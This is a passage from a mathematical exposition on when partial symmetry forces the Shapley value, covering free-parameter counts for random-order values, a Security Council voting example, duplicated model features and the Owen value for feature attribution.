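| Fourth exception | 9 | 1,512 | 2,520 | No |

The five-player group shows the difference between the two properties. It can map any set of three players onto any other, but only two of its permutations map a given set of three onto itself, which is too few to move one player to each of the set's three positions.

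Kubena and Franck mistakenly attribute a fifth exception, a group of order 10 on five players, to Beaumont and Peterson, whose 1955 paper explicitly rules it out. The error is harmless because the group's order is not divisible by 60. *The Classification of Partition Homogeneous Groups with Applications to Semigroup Theory* (2013) also gives four exceptions.

Divisibility is necessary but not sufficient, so the six-player group needs a direct check. Kubena and Franck build it from the permutations of five objects. The cycles that move all five objects generate six cyclic groups, which are the players, and every permutation of the objects also permutes these players. Swapping two objects swaps the players in three pairs, and a cycle of three objects moves the players in two cycles of three. A cycle of four objects moves four players in one cycle, and a cycle of five moves five. So for each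 size from two to five, the group can move the members of some coalition around in a cycle without changing which players belong to it. Because the group is set-transitive, the same is true of every coalition of that size. The group can also move any of the six players to any other.

A tournament schedule gives a more concrete description of the exceptional group. Six teams play five rounds of three matches each, so that each pair of teams meets exactly once. The group consists of all relabellings of the teams that preserve this schedule, apart from the order of the rounds. A model whose features had exactly this symmetry would be unusual.

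### Why the even permutations are enough

A permutation is even if it results from an even number of swaps. A single swap is not even, so symmetry under the even permutations doesn't directly require that exchanging only two players exchanges their credits. Surprisingly, this symmetry still forces the Shapley value.

Even permutations are enough because the proof needs symmetry only in unanimity games. Suppose there are four players and R is {1,2}. The permutation that swaps 1 with 2 and also swaps 3 with 4 is even. It leaves u_R unchanged, because players 3 and 4 have no effect in that game, so the double swap has the same effect there as the forbidden single swap. The same argument works for any coalition with at least two players outside it. If fewer than two are outside, R has at least three members, and an even permutation can rotate three of them.

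With three players, only player 3 is outside {1,2}, so it has no other outside player to swap with. The rotations of three features, which are exactly the even permutations, therefore leave one share free.

In chemistry, for example, four groups of atoms attached to a carbon atom sit at the corners of a tetrahedron. Rotating the tetrahedron produces exactly the 12 even permutations of its corners, and reflections produce the odd ones. A model that distinguishes a molecule from its mirror image may be symmetric under the rotations but not the reflections. If the four attached groups are the players, requiring symmetry under the rotations alone still forces the Shapley value, which is also symmetric under reflections.

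### Other distributions of orders that give the Shapley value

Kubena and Franck show that a random-order value is G-symmetric if its distribution over arrival orders stays the same when members of G relabel the players. By the theorem, if G is also supertransitive, that value must be the Shapley value, even if the distribution is not uniform.

For four or more players, we can therefore give each even order the probability s/n! and each odd order the probability (2 − s)/n!, for any s from 0 to 2. An order is even if an even number of swaps turns it into 1, 2, ..., n. With s = 2, the odd orders never occur. Four players could thus arrive in one of just 12 orders, each with probability 1/12:

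1234, 1342, 1423, 2143, 2314, 2431, 3124, 3241, 3412, 4132, 4213, 4321.

Player 1 comes before player 2 in six of them, and every player comes last in three.

We can also verify the result by counting. Fix a coalition R and a member i. There are at least three other players, so at least two of them are both in R or both outside it. Swapping these two in an order does not affect whether i is the last member of R to arrive, but it turns an even order into an odd one and vice versa. Player i is therefore last in R in equally many even and odd orders, so moving probability from one type to the other does not change i's share. With three players in total, one of the other two may be in R and the other outside, so the argument fails.

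For six players, the exceptional group needs even fewer orders. Applying its 120 relabellings to any one order gives 120 of the 720 orders, and drawing uniformly from these yields the Shapley value.

The distributions over player orders that give the Shapley value have n! − n·2^(n−1) + 2^n − 2 free parameters. (Kubena and Franck's printed formula has the two exponents interchanged.) The number is 0 for three players, where only the uniform distribution works, 6 for four players and 70 for five. Anyone who uses a non-uniform distribution to depart from the Shapley value should therefore check that the credits change.

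### Quick tests for a given group

A single pair of players is often enough to show that uniqueness fails. If no member of G swaps i and j, the stabiliser of {i,j} fixes both players, so the pair's dividend can be split in any proportion. A group is called generously transitive if, for every pair of players, some member swaps them, as defined in *Generously transitive group action* on Groupprops, an online group theory reference.

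This test settles many practical cases. If a model uses age and no justified relabelling moves age to another feature, then any pair containing age makes the value non-unique. The value is also not unique if the features fall into two classes that no relabelling mixes. With at least two features, a group of odd order never forces a single value, because a permutation that swaps two features must be applied an even number of times to return every feature to its place.

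Passing the pair test does not establish uniqueness. The ring with reflections and the five-player group of order 20 can both exchange any two players, and both fail on triples. A complete test follows from the classification and needs only the order of G, which standard algebra software can compute from a list of generating permutations. G forces the Shapley value if and only if one of these holds:

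- its order is n!;
- its order is n!/2 and there are at least four players;
- its order is 120, there are six players, and none of them stays fixed under all of G.

The last condition excludes the group that permutes five of the six players freely and never moves the sixth, which also has order 120.

Users tend to justify exchanges one swap at a time, for example by showing that two sensors are copies of each other. Neither the group of even permutations nor the exceptional six-player group contains a swap, so a user who accepts even one swap gets a unique value only by accepting all n! permutations. That means linking every feature to every other through a chain of justified swaps.

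### Young's monotonicity axiom does not restore uniqueness

Other axioms also single out the Shapley value under full symmetry, so we can ask whether they do better under partial symmetry. The best-known alternative uses strong monotonicity, from Young (1982), *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*. This condition requires that if player i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in game v as in game w, then i's credit is at least as large in v. Young proved, without assuming linearity or the null-player axiom, that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric value that satisfies strong monotonicity.

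Strong monotonicity is attractive for attribution because it means that if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition after a model is retrained, its credit should not fall. But the condition alone does not determine a single value. Every random-order value satisfies it, because each one averages a feature's marginal contributions with fixed, non-negative weights.

This is enough to defeat uniqueness for any group that is not supertransitive. Let φ be a G-symmetric quasi-value other than the Shapley value, such as the one constructed in the proof. It is a weighted sum over arrival orders, in which the order π has some weight w_π, possibly negative. Now mix a small fraction ε of φ with a fraction 1 − ε of the Shapley value. The order π gets the weight

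(1 − ε)/n! + ε·w_π.

The Shapley value gives every order the positive weight 1/n!, so the mixture's weights are all non-negative when ε is small enough. The mixture is then a random-order value that is efficient, G-symmetric and strongly monotonic, and it differs from the Shapley value.

This can leave a lot of room. In the ring with reflections, suppose feature 2 gets a share m of the dividend of {1,2,3}, the middle feature of every other triple gets the same share, and every other coalition splits its dividend equally. The weight on feature 2's marginal contribution to its opposite, feature 4, is then m − 1/4, and the weight on its contribution to a neighbour is 1/4 − m/2. These and all the other weights are non-negative exactly when m lies between 1/4 and 1/2. By Weber's theorem, which Clark and Montgomery-Smith restate, an efficient rule with non-negative weights on marginal contributions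 is a random-order value. Strong monotonicity therefore allows the middle feature of a triple anything from a quarter to half of the triple's dividend.

Dropping linearity also admits rules that are not quasi-values. Besner (2019), in *Parallel axiomatizations of weighted and multiweighted Shapley values, random order values*, gives an example in which two players split their joint dividend equally if it is positive, but one bears a third of it and the other two thirds if it is negative. For two redundant features with a dividend of −10, the deductions would be 3.33 and 6.67. The rule is efficient and strongly monotonic, but it is not linear, because the proportions depend on the sign of the dividend. Besner adds two conditions to recover exactly the random-order values. The first gives every player zero in the game where all worths are zero. The second, roughly, fixes the ratio in which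 two players who contribute only together share a change in worth.

Khmelnitskaya's 1999 result, cited earlier as a way to obtain the random-order values without assuming linearity, has a similar problem. In an *Erratum* (2009), Khmelnitskaya withdrew the main result after finding that an example in the original paper was a counterexample to it. The characterisations by Weber and by Clark and Montgomery-Smith both assume linearity, so the erratum does not affect them.

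Young's proof does not carry over directly, even for the group of even permutations. It applies symmetry to games that combine several unanimity games, such as u_{12} + u_{123} with four players. Players 1 and 2 tie in this game, but swapping 3 with 4 changes it, so the double swap (1 with 2 and 3 with 4) is no longer available. Kubena and Franck avoid this problem by using linearity to treat each unanimity game separately.

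### Games with a continuum of players

By contrast, requiring full symmetry can rule out every value in games with a continuum of players, where each individual is negligible, as in a model of a market with many small traders. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley showed that no value on all of BV, a broad class of such games, respects all relabellings.

Monderer and Ruckle (1990), in *On the Symmetry Axiom for Values of Nonatomic Games*, trace the obstacle to the game that is worth 1 when everyone is present and 0 otherwise. Every relabelling leaves this game unchanged, so a fully symmetric value would have to spread a total credit of 1 in a way that no relabelling alters. Giving each of n players 1/n works, but with a continuum of players, a relabelling can carry a set onto a larger set that contains it, and no such spread exists. Monderer and Ruckle prove that values do exist on BV for certain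 smaller groups, including every group in which any finite set of relabellings generates a finite subgroup.

That result concerns existence, but smaller groups can also be enough for uniqueness. Monderer proved this in 1986 for a standard class of smooth games built from a fixed population measure, which assigns each set of players its share of the population. If a value on this class is linear and efficient, satisfies the dummy axiom and gives non-negative credits in monotone games, it only has to respect the relabellings that preserve the measure to be the usual value.

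In a continuum, a region with three times the population of another can be divided into three parts that each match the smaller region, so measure-preserving relabellings can swap the smaller region with any of those parts. Players in a finite game cannot be divided this way. If three players represent populations of 1, 2 and 3, only the identity preserves the measure, so every quasi-value satisfies the symmetry condition.

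## Measuring how much of the attribution is left free

If the justified exchanges do not form a supertransitive group, infinitely many rules satisfy the axioms, but the number of free parameters varies widely. There is one when the justified exchanges are the rotations of three features, and there are 4,097 when there are ten features and no justified exchanges. A user can count the free parameters from the group alone, then work out how much they can change the credits for a particular prediction.

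### Counting the free parameters

The table of shares from the uniqueness proof has an entry a(i,R) for every player i in a coalition R. G-symmetry makes two entries equal whenever some member of G carries one pair (i,R) to the other, so the table has one separate entry for each orbit of pairs. Each column must also sum to 1. Coalitions in the same orbit impose the same condition, which leaves one condition for each orbit of non-empty coalitions. No entry appears in two different conditions, so each condition removes exactly one free choice. Kubena and Franck therefore obtain

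free parameters = (orbits of pairs (i,R) with i in R) − (orbits of non-empty coalitions R).

Burnside's lemma, a standard result about permutation groups, avoids listing the orbits. The number of orbits equals the number of objects that a permutation in G leaves in place, averaged over G. Let c(π) be the number of cycles of π, counting each unmoved player as a cycle of length one, and let f(π) be the number of unmoved players. A coalition stays in place if it contains all or none of each cycle, so 2^c(π) coalitions do, including the empty one. A pair (i,R) stays in place if R does and i is an unmoved member of R, which gives f(π) · 2^(c(π)−1) pairs. Subtracting and averaging gives

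free parameters = 1 + (1/|G|) Σ 2^c(π) · (f(π)/2 − 1), summed over all π in G.

For six players in a ring, with the six rotations as G, the identity contributes 64 · 2 = 128. The two rotations by one place each have a single cycle and contribute −2, the two rotations by two places contribute −4 each, and the half-turn contributes −8. The contributions sum to 108, and dividing by 6 and adding 1 gives 19 free parameters.

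| Justified exchanges of six players | Permutations in G | Orbits of pairs | Orbits of coalitions | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 192 | 63 | 129 |
| One swap | 2 | 128 | 47 | 81 |
| Rotations of a ring | 6 | 32 | 13 | 19 |
| Rotations and reflections of a ring | 12 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Any exchange inside each of two blocks of three | 36 | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| The same, plus exchanging the two blocks | 72 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
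| All permutations | 720 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The size of the symmetry group is only a rough guide to how many parameters are left free. The ring's 12 symmetries leave fewer free parameters than the 36 permutations within the blocks, because those permutations never move a player from one block to the other.

The free parameters are quicker to count when the players form blocks. Suppose G contains every exchange inside each block and nothing else. Then the orbit of a coalition depends only on how many members it takes from each block, and members of the same block get equal shares of its dividend. With two blocks, only the split between the blocks is free, which gives one parameter for each way of taking at least one player from each. The number of free parameters is the product of the two block sizes, here 3 × 3 = 9. If the blocks can also change places, a coalition with equal numbers from both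 must split its dividend equally between them. When the numbers differ, the split for one member from the first block and two from the second also determines the split for two from the first and one from the second, and likewise for other unequal numbers. This leaves three free parameters, one each for coalitions that take one and two members from the blocks, one and three, and two and three.

More blocks mean more freedom. For k blocks of sizes n_1, ..., n_k, Kubena and Franck's formula is

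1 + (Σ n_r/(1 + n_r) − 1) · Π (1 + n_r).

Six players in three blocks of two have 28 free parameters, about three times as many as in two blocks of three.

### The single free number under rotation

For three players and the rotations, there are four orbits of pairs and three of coalitions, which gives the single free number found earlier. Call it t, so that the credits are (t, 1 − t, 0) in the unanimity game u_{12}, (0, t, 1 − t) in u_{23} and (1 − t, 0, t) in u_{13}. For an arbitrary game,

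φ_1(v) = Δ_1 + t·Δ_12 + (1 − t)·Δ_13 + Δ_123/3.

This differs from player 1's Shapley credit by (t − 1/2)(Δ_12 − Δ_13).

The range of t depends on what else the user requires.

| Requirement | Range of t |
|---|---|
| Linearity, efficiency, null player and rotation symmetry | Any real number |
| The same, with no negative share of any dividend | 0 to 1 |
| The same, for a random-order value | 1/3 to 2/3 |

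In game theory, attributions that use non-negative shares form the Harsanyi set, and those from random orders form the Weber set. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, recommend both as sources of new attribution methods. The Weber set is smaller, as the case t = 0 shows. Player 2 then gets the whole dividend of {1,2}, player 3 that of {2,3}, and player 1 that of {1,3}. A random-order value could do this only if player 2 always arrived after 1, player 3 after 2, and player 1 after 3, which is impossible. Every order satisfies one or two of these conditions. Rotation symmetry gives all three the same probability, which must therefore lie between 1/3 and 2/3.

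There is a general test for whether a table of shares comes from random orders. Let q(i,S) be the probability that player i's arrival completes exactly the coalition S. Player i is last among the members of R whenever its arrival completes some coalition that contains R, so a(i,R) is the sum of q(i,S) over all S that contain R. Solving these equations for q gives

q(i,R) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|R|) · a(i,S), summed over all S that contain R.

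A table gives a random-order value exactly when none of these numbers is negative. Dehez credits this result to Vasil'ev and to *Characterizations of the Random Order Values by Harsanyi Payoff Vectors* (Derks, van der Laan and Vasil'ev, 2006). In the rotation example, q(1,{1,2}) is t − 1/3 and q(2,{1,2}) is 2/3 − t, so t must again lie between 1/3 and 2/3, inclusive.

### Building symmetric rules by averaging over orders

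Kubena and Franck's condition is that relabelling by G leaves the distribution of arrival orders unchanged. A rule that meets it can be built from any arrival order by applying every permutation in G and drawing uniformly from the resulting |G| orders. Repeating this for every starting order sorts the n! orders into n!/|G| classes, and any mixture of the uniform distributions on these classes gives a G-symmetric value.

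Rotation sorts the six orders of three players into the two classes described earlier, which give t = 1/3 and t = 2/3, and mixtures give everything in between. Mixing classes this way produces every G-symmetric random-order value. Even if a G-symmetric value comes from an uneven distribution of orders, averaging that distribution over G doesn't change the credits, because it averages the value with identical relabelled copies of itself.

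Raut (2003), in *Symmetry Axiom and Haar Measure for Random Order Shapley Value of Games*, describes the same construction in terms of Haar measure, a way of weighting the members of a group that does not change when all of them are multiplied by one fixed member. On a finite group, the only such probability distribution is the uniform one. The more abstract version also extends to certain infinite groups, and so to games with a continuum of players. Haar measure is unique up to scale, but this does not make the G-symmetric value unique, because it fixes the weights only within one class of orders. A different starting order can lead to another class and another value, as t = 1/3 and t = 2/3 show.

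There are usually many more classes than free parameters. Six players in two blocks of three have 720/36 = 20 classes, and so 19 weights to choose, but the value has only 9 free parameters. The weights can therefore shift in 10 independent directions without changing any player's credit. With no symmetry, the corrected version of Kubena and Franck's count gives 590 such directions for six players. With four or more features, a random-order value can equal the Shapley value even when the orders are not equally likely. Il Idrissi and colleagues state as a theorem that this is impossible, which is true only for up to three features.

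For blocks, random arrival times are often easier to work with than lists of orders. Each player draws a time between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and players in the same block draw from the same distribution. The resulting value is symmetric within blocks. Not every value with this symmetry comes from independent times alone. *Value theory without symmetry* proves that when every block has infinitely many players, the quasi-values with this symmetry are the random path values. In these, chance first picks a distribution of times for each block, and the players then draw their own times from it. The extra step allows, for example, either of two blocks to come first as a whole with equal probability. (Its definition of a quasi-value, unlike Kubena and Franck's, leads only to random-order values.)

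### From the rule to one attribution

A user who wants to explain one prediction needs the credits in one game, and these may vary much less than the rule does. By linearity,

φ_i(v) = Σ a(i,R) · Δ_R, summed over all coalitions R that contain i.

A single player always receives all of its own dividend, so quasi-values can differ only in how they divide the interaction dividends, those of coalitions with two or more players. If the model is additive on the inputs that the game uses, these dividends are all zero and every quasi-value gives the same credits, whatever G is. If the features interact only in pairs, the shares in coalitions of three or more have no effect.

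Symmetry of the game itself can also remove the ambiguity. If v is invariant under G and G can carry any player to any other, all credits are equal and each player gets v(N)/n. The rule may still have free parameters, but they don't affect the credits. In the rotation example, invariance makes the three pair dividends equal, so the term (t − 1/2)(Δ_12 − Δ_13) is zero for every t.

More generally, suppose the players of an invariant game form k orbits under G. The credits then depend only on how v(N) is divided among the orbits, and at most k − 1 numbers are needed to specify that division, however many parameters the rule has.

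A small market in *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players* (Kiang, 2026) illustrates both points. Two players each hold a left glove and two each hold a right glove. A coalition is worth the number of complete pairs it can make, so all four players together are worth 2. Suppose a user treats players as interchangeable only within each side. If the left-glove holders always arrive first, they add nothing and the right-glove holders get the whole 2, while the reverse order gives the whole 2 to the left-glove holders. Both rules are symmetric within each side, so the axioms do not determine how the two sides divide the total.

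But exchanging the two sides as a whole also leaves this game unchanged. If the user can justify adding that exchange to G, then G can map any player to any other, and each player gets 1/2. One parameter is still free, because in a coalition of two left gloves and one right glove, the player with the right glove may take any share of the dividend, but it doesn't affect the credits in this market.

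### Computing the range of each credit

If the game is not invariant, the user can compute the smallest and largest credit that each feature can receive. This range is informative only if the rule must be a random-order value. Without a condition on signs, each credit is a linear function of parameters that can take any real value, so the credit is either fixed or can be any real number.

For random-order values the problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve. Its variables are the probabilities q(i,S) defined above. To find the range for feature i, minimise and then maximise

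Σ q(i,S) · [v(S) − v(S \ {i})], summed over all S that contain i,

where S \ {i} is S without player i, subject to these conditions:

1. No q(j,S) is negative.
2. The probabilities q(j,N) sum to 1 over all players j.
3. For every other non-empty coalition S, the sum of q(j,S) over members j of S equals the sum of q(k, S ∪ {k}) over players k outside S.
4. q(g(j),g(S)) = q(j,S) for every g in G.

Dehez gives the second and third conditions, which go back to Weber. The third works like conservation of flow in a network. Both sides equal the probability that, at some point, exactly the members of S have arrived. The left side sums over the ways of reaching that point, and the right side over the ways of leaving it. The fourth condition lets the program use a single variable for each orbit of pairs.

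The range for feature i can be found without a solver in two cases. If G contains only the identity, the range runs from i's smallest marginal contribution to its largest, because for any coalition without i, some order puts exactly that coalition before i. In the rent model, this gives a range of 40 to 100 euros for floor area and 20 to 80 for district. If there are few classes of orders, the user can average i's marginal contribution over each class and take the smallest and largest averages as the ends of the range.

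The ranges are not independent. Floor area can get 100 euros only when district gets 20, since the two must add up to 120. A ranking should therefore be checked by minimising the difference φ_i(v) − φ_j(v) under the same conditions, not by comparing the two ranges. If the minimum is above zero, feature i outranks feature j under every random-order value that respects G. In the rent model, the difference between floor area and district runs from −40 to 80, so these axioms do not determine which feature matters more.

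Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, propose a less computationally demanding sensitivity test called priority sweeping. Each player has a positive weight, and a larger weight makes the player more likely to arrive late. The analyst varies one player's weight, keeps the others fixed, and observes how the credits change. Lee and colleagues recommend the test for flagging contributors whose credit is unstable.

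Sweeping explores a single curve through the set of possible rules, so it can show that a credit is unstable but not that it is stable. For example, in a committee of three that decides by majority, any group of two or more has worth 1, so a member adds worth only by arriving second. Suppose the analyst varies one member's weight λ and keeps the other two at 1. With no restrictions on the order, that member's credit is its probability of arriving second, 2λ/((λ + 1)(λ + 2)). This approaches 0 at both extremes of λ and peaks at about 0.34 when λ is the square root of 2. But a rule that always places this member second and shuffles the other two gives it a credit of 1, while still treating the other two symmetrically. The sweep therefore covers only about a third of the full range from 0 to 1.

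### The UN Security Council

Voting in the United Nations Security Council shows how much an attribution can depend on the choice of attribution rule, even when the game is not in dispute. The council has five permanent members, each with a veto, and ten elected members. In Kiang's version of the game, a coalition is worth 1 if it has at least nine members and includes all five permanent ones, and 0 otherwise.

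Exchanging any two permanent members, or any two elected members, leaves the game unchanged, but exchanging a permanent member with an elected one changes it. The justified exchanges therefore leave 5 × 10 = 50 free parameters.

Under the Shapley value, an elected member gets credit only when it arrives just after all five permanent members and exactly three elected ones. The ten elected members together get 8/429, or about 1.9%, and the permanent members get the remaining 98.1%. Other rules give very different answers:

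| How members arrive | All permanent members | Each permanent member | Each elected member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent members first | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Blocks shuffled, then members inside each (Owen value) | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Independent times, permanent members tending to be early | 63.6% | 12.7% | 3.6% |
| All orders equally likely (Shapley value) | 98.1% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Elected members first | 100% | 20% | 0% |

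All five are random-order values and treat members of the same block alike. If the permanent members always come first, the fourth elected member to arrive completes the majority and gets the credit. If the elected members come first, the last permanent member to arrive gets it. Mixing these two rules can give the permanent members any total share of the credit from 0% to 100%.

In the middle row, each elected member's arrival time is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and each permanent member's is such a number raised to the fifth power. The latest of the five permanent arrival times is then also uniform, so the number of elected members who arrive before the last permanent member is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10. A permanent member completes the majority if that number is at least 4, which has probability 7/11.

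Only seven of the 50 parameters affect these differences. A coalition has a non-zero dividend only if it contains all five permanent members and at least four elected ones, which leaves one parameter for each number of elected members from four to ten. Because the game has two orbits, those seven parameters affect the credits only through the permanent members' total.

The same dividends show why non-negative shares are too weak a safeguard. Adding up the dividends of all coalitions with a given number of elected members gives these totals:

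| Elected members in the coalition | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total dividend | 210 | −1,008 | 2,100 | −2,400 | 1,575 | −560 | 84 |

The totals sum to 1, as efficiency requires. But a rule could give the permanent members all of the positive totals and none of the negative ones. They would then receive 3,969 in a game worth 1, and the elected members would receive −3,968. This rule would still be linear, efficient and symmetric within blocks, and every member's share of each total would be 0 or more. A user who wants meaningful ranges should therefore require random orders.

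One argument for the Shapley figure is that nobody has grounds for favouring any arrival order. Il Idrissi and colleagues note that the uniform distribution over orders has maximum entropy, meaning roughly that it adds the least information. But this argument depends on treating the 15 members as the units to shuffle. Someone equally ignorant about the order of the two blocks could shuffle the blocks first and get 50%.

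Il Idrissi and colleagues also consider the choice of rule less crucial than the choice of game. That is plausible for nearly additive models, where most rules agree. It fails for the Security Council, where changing the rule in the same game can move the permanent members' total anywhere from zero to the full amount.

### Kiang's uniqueness result

Kiang appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The paper studies games with blocks of interchangeable players, using the Security Council as an example, and reports that when there are two blocks, the Shapley value is the only symmetric solution that satisfies linearity, efficiency and the null-player axiom.

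The two results are compatible because they impose different symmetry conditions on the value. Kiang assumes that the *games* are invariant under exchanges within blocks, but defines a symmetric *value* as one that respects every permutation, including those that swap a permanent member with an elected one. With that definition, uniqueness is Shapley's original theorem and holds for any number of blocks. The 50 free parameters appear when the value has to respect only the exchanges that leave the council's game unchanged.

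Kiang's proof shows how far the stronger assumption, symmetry under all permutations of the players, narrows the choice of value. It splits the space of games into pieces that these permutations do not mix. A linear value that respects all permutations must give zero credit on most of these pieces, and 2n − 1 numbers (29 for the council) describe its behaviour on the rest. Efficiency and the null-player axiom then determine all 29. A value that is symmetric only within blocks may give nonzero credit on the pieces where a fully symmetric value must give zero.

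Restricting the games to those with the council's symmetry does not restore uniqueness. Kiang calculates that these games form a space of 65 dimensions, compared with 32,767 for all games with 15 players. The smaller space has a basis of 65 games, one for each possible combination of permanent and elected member counts. Each basis game is the sum of the unanimity games of all coalitions with those counts. In 15 of them only one block has any effect, so the null-player axiom gives that block the entire worth. In the other 50 both blocks matter, and the axioms do not determine how to divide the worth between them.

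Adding equal treatment of tied players within this smaller space narrows the attribution only a little. If a permanent member ties with an elected member in a game with the council's symmetry, then all 15 members tie and a coalition's worth depends only on its size. Equal treatment in such games imposes 14 new conditions, one for each coalition size from 2 to 15, and leaves 36 parameters free. Getting to the Shapley value requires equal shares in games that lack the council's symmetry, such as the unanimity game of one particular permanent member and two particular elected ones.

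The reduction to 65 dimensions is still useful for computation, whichever rule the user prefers. A coalition's worth depends only on how many members it has from each block, so the user needs 65 worths instead of 32,767. For the same reason, the linear program needs only 115 variables instead of 245,760.

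## Duplicated features and values that credit blocks

The Security Council's blocks come from its voting rules. Blocks among a model's inputs often arise because the same information enters more than once, as when two sensors record one temperature. Treating exact copies as interchangeable is easy to justify, but it does not determine how much total credit the copied information should get.

### What a copy does to the Shapley value

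Suppose a model outputs 1 when features A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Now suppose the model receives A twice, as A1 and A2, and outputs 1 when B is present with at least one copy. The pairs {A1, B} and {A2, B} each have a dividend of 1, and the triple has a dividend of −1. Each copy therefore gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and B gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. The total for A's information has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, although the copy added no information and B is no more necessary than before.

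The arrival orders show where the credit went:

| Order | Who raises the worth to 1 | Probability, Shapley value | Probability, Owen value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B | B | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| A2, A1, B | B | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| A1, B, A2 | B | 1/6 | 0 |
| A2, B, A1 | B | 1/6 | 0 |
| B, A1, A2 | A1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| B, A2, A1 | A2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

B gets the credit unless it arrives before every copy of A. With m copies, B arrives first with probability 1/(m + 1), so the copies together get 1/(m + 1) of the credit. With nine copies, for example, they get a tenth.

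Requiring equal treatment of the copies does not prevent this. The group G that contains only the identity and the swap of A1 with A2 leaves two parameters free. Among rules that shuffle the copies, B gets no credit if it always comes first and all the credit if it always comes last. Mixing these two rules can give B any credit from 0 to 1, and the copies share the rest equally.

Copying can also raise a feature's total. Only the first copy to arrive can add anything, and it tends to arrive earlier when there are more copies. Arriving early is a disadvantage in the example, because A adds nothing before B, but it is an advantage in a submodular game, where a player's marginal contribution never grows as the coalition gets larger. If A and B are each sufficient alone, they get 1/2 each. Copying A produces three tied players with 1/3 each, so A's total rises to 2/3. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues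 (2020) studied this as a form of manipulation in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. A seller in a data market who is paid by Shapley value can earn more by submitting the same data under several names.

*What makes you unique?* (Seiler, Mase and Owen, 2022) works out the effect of duplication on a measure of how much each variable helps to identify a person in a dataset. With two variables, the second gets credit for half the information it carries alone plus half of what it adds once the first is known. If the first variable is duplicated, as a phone number nearly duplicates an email address, these weights become 1/3 and 2/3, so the second variable loses credit whenever its information overlaps with the first's.

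### The Owen value

Guillermo Owen's 1977 solution, the Owen value, takes a list of blocks as an additional input. As in the Security Council example, it shuffles the blocks and then the players inside each block, so the members of a block always arrive together. For the duplicated feature, the blocks are {A1, A2} and {B}. This rules out the two orders in which B arrives between the copies, and the other four each have probability 1/4. Each copy gets 1/4 and B gets 1/2, so A's total is back to 1/2.

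He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, give the same rule in terms of dividends. Write m_R for the number of blocks with at least one member in R, and B(i) for the block of player i. Then

Ow_i(v) = Σ Δ_R / (m_R · |B(i) ∩ R|), summed over all coalitions R that contain i.

Each dividend is split equally among the blocks involved, and each block's share is then split equally among its members in R. A1 receives 1/2 from the pair with B and −1/4 from the triple, so its total is again 1/4.

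The Owen value preserves A's total because each block receives its Shapley value in the quotient game, the game whose players are the blocks. In any order the rule allows, the members of a block arrive consecutively, so their added worths sum to the worth with the whole block present minus the worth just before it arrived. This difference is the block's marginal contribution in the quotient game, and since all orders of the blocks are equally likely, its expected value is the block's Shapley value there. Adding a copy of A to A's block doesn't change the worth of any union of whole blocks, so the quotient game and every block's total stay the same.

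This also removes a dependence on inputs that never occur. Let all features be 0 or 1, with an all-zero baseline, and compare three models that agree whenever the copies agree:

| Model | Each copy, Shapley | B, Shapley | A's total, Shapley | A's total, Owen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B · max(A1, A2) | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| B · (A1 + A2)/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B · min(A1, A2) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

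The three models are indistinguishable on real data. The Shapley totals differ because they depend on the outputs when one copy is present and the other is set to zero. The Owen totals depend only on coalitions that contain both copies or neither.

### The axiom that restores uniqueness

He and colleagues list the five axioms with which Owen characterised the rule. Three are efficiency, the null-player axiom and additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums of games. The other two take the place of Shapley's symmetry axiom:

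1. Symmetry within blocks: two tied members of the same block get equal credit.
2. Symmetry between blocks: two blocks that tie in the quotient game get equal totals.

The proof of uniqueness follows Shapley's up to the step that divides a coalition R's dividend among its members. In the unanimity game u_R, the worth appears only when all the blocks with members in R are present. These blocks are therefore symmetric in the quotient game and get equal totals. Within each block, the members of R are also symmetric and split the block's total equally, which gives the dividend formula above.

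Without symmetry between blocks, the other four axioms allow B's credit to take any value from 0 to 1, so this axiom makes the answer unique. It does not follow from exchanging players, because it gives the two blocks equal totals even though no permutation of A1, A2 and B can exchange a block of two with a block of one.

Even when the blocks have equal size, permutation symmetries are not enough to make the value unique. For the blocks {1, 2} and {3, 4}, let G be the group generated by the exchanges inside each block and the exchange of the two blocks. G consists of the eight symmetries of the earlier ring with reflections, with opposite features as blocks, so one parameter stays free, namely player 3's share in the unanimity game of {1, 2, 3}. The Shapley value gives each of the three players 1/3, while the Owen value gives 1/4 each to players 1 and 2 and 1/2 to player 3. Both values are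 symmetric under all eight permutations. The Owen value gives player 3 the largest share possible for any random-order value with these symmetries, because its orderings keep each block's members together.

Other characterisations also need a principle about blocks. He et al. replace symmetry between blocks with a weaker version, which applies only if no member of either block adds anything unless every member of the other is present. They then need a further condition that carries credits over from one game to another. A user who objects to equal totals for tied blocks will have to decide whether these two conditions are easier to accept.

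### Crediting a block as a single player

A user who needs only block totals can treat each block as one player. Kwon, Lee and Pouliot (2024), in *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model*, do this for the parameters of economic models, for example to compare the causes of capital misallocation in China and the United States. They show that the resulting rule is the only one that satisfies Shapley's four axioms, applied to the blocks. This is Shapley's theorem with fewer players, and it still requires full symmetry between blocks.

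Treating blocks as players gives each block the same total as adding up its members' Owen credits. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls this the quotient game property. Adding up ordinary Shapley credits generally gives different totals, so a chart that sums them by category is not a substitute for treating blocks as players.

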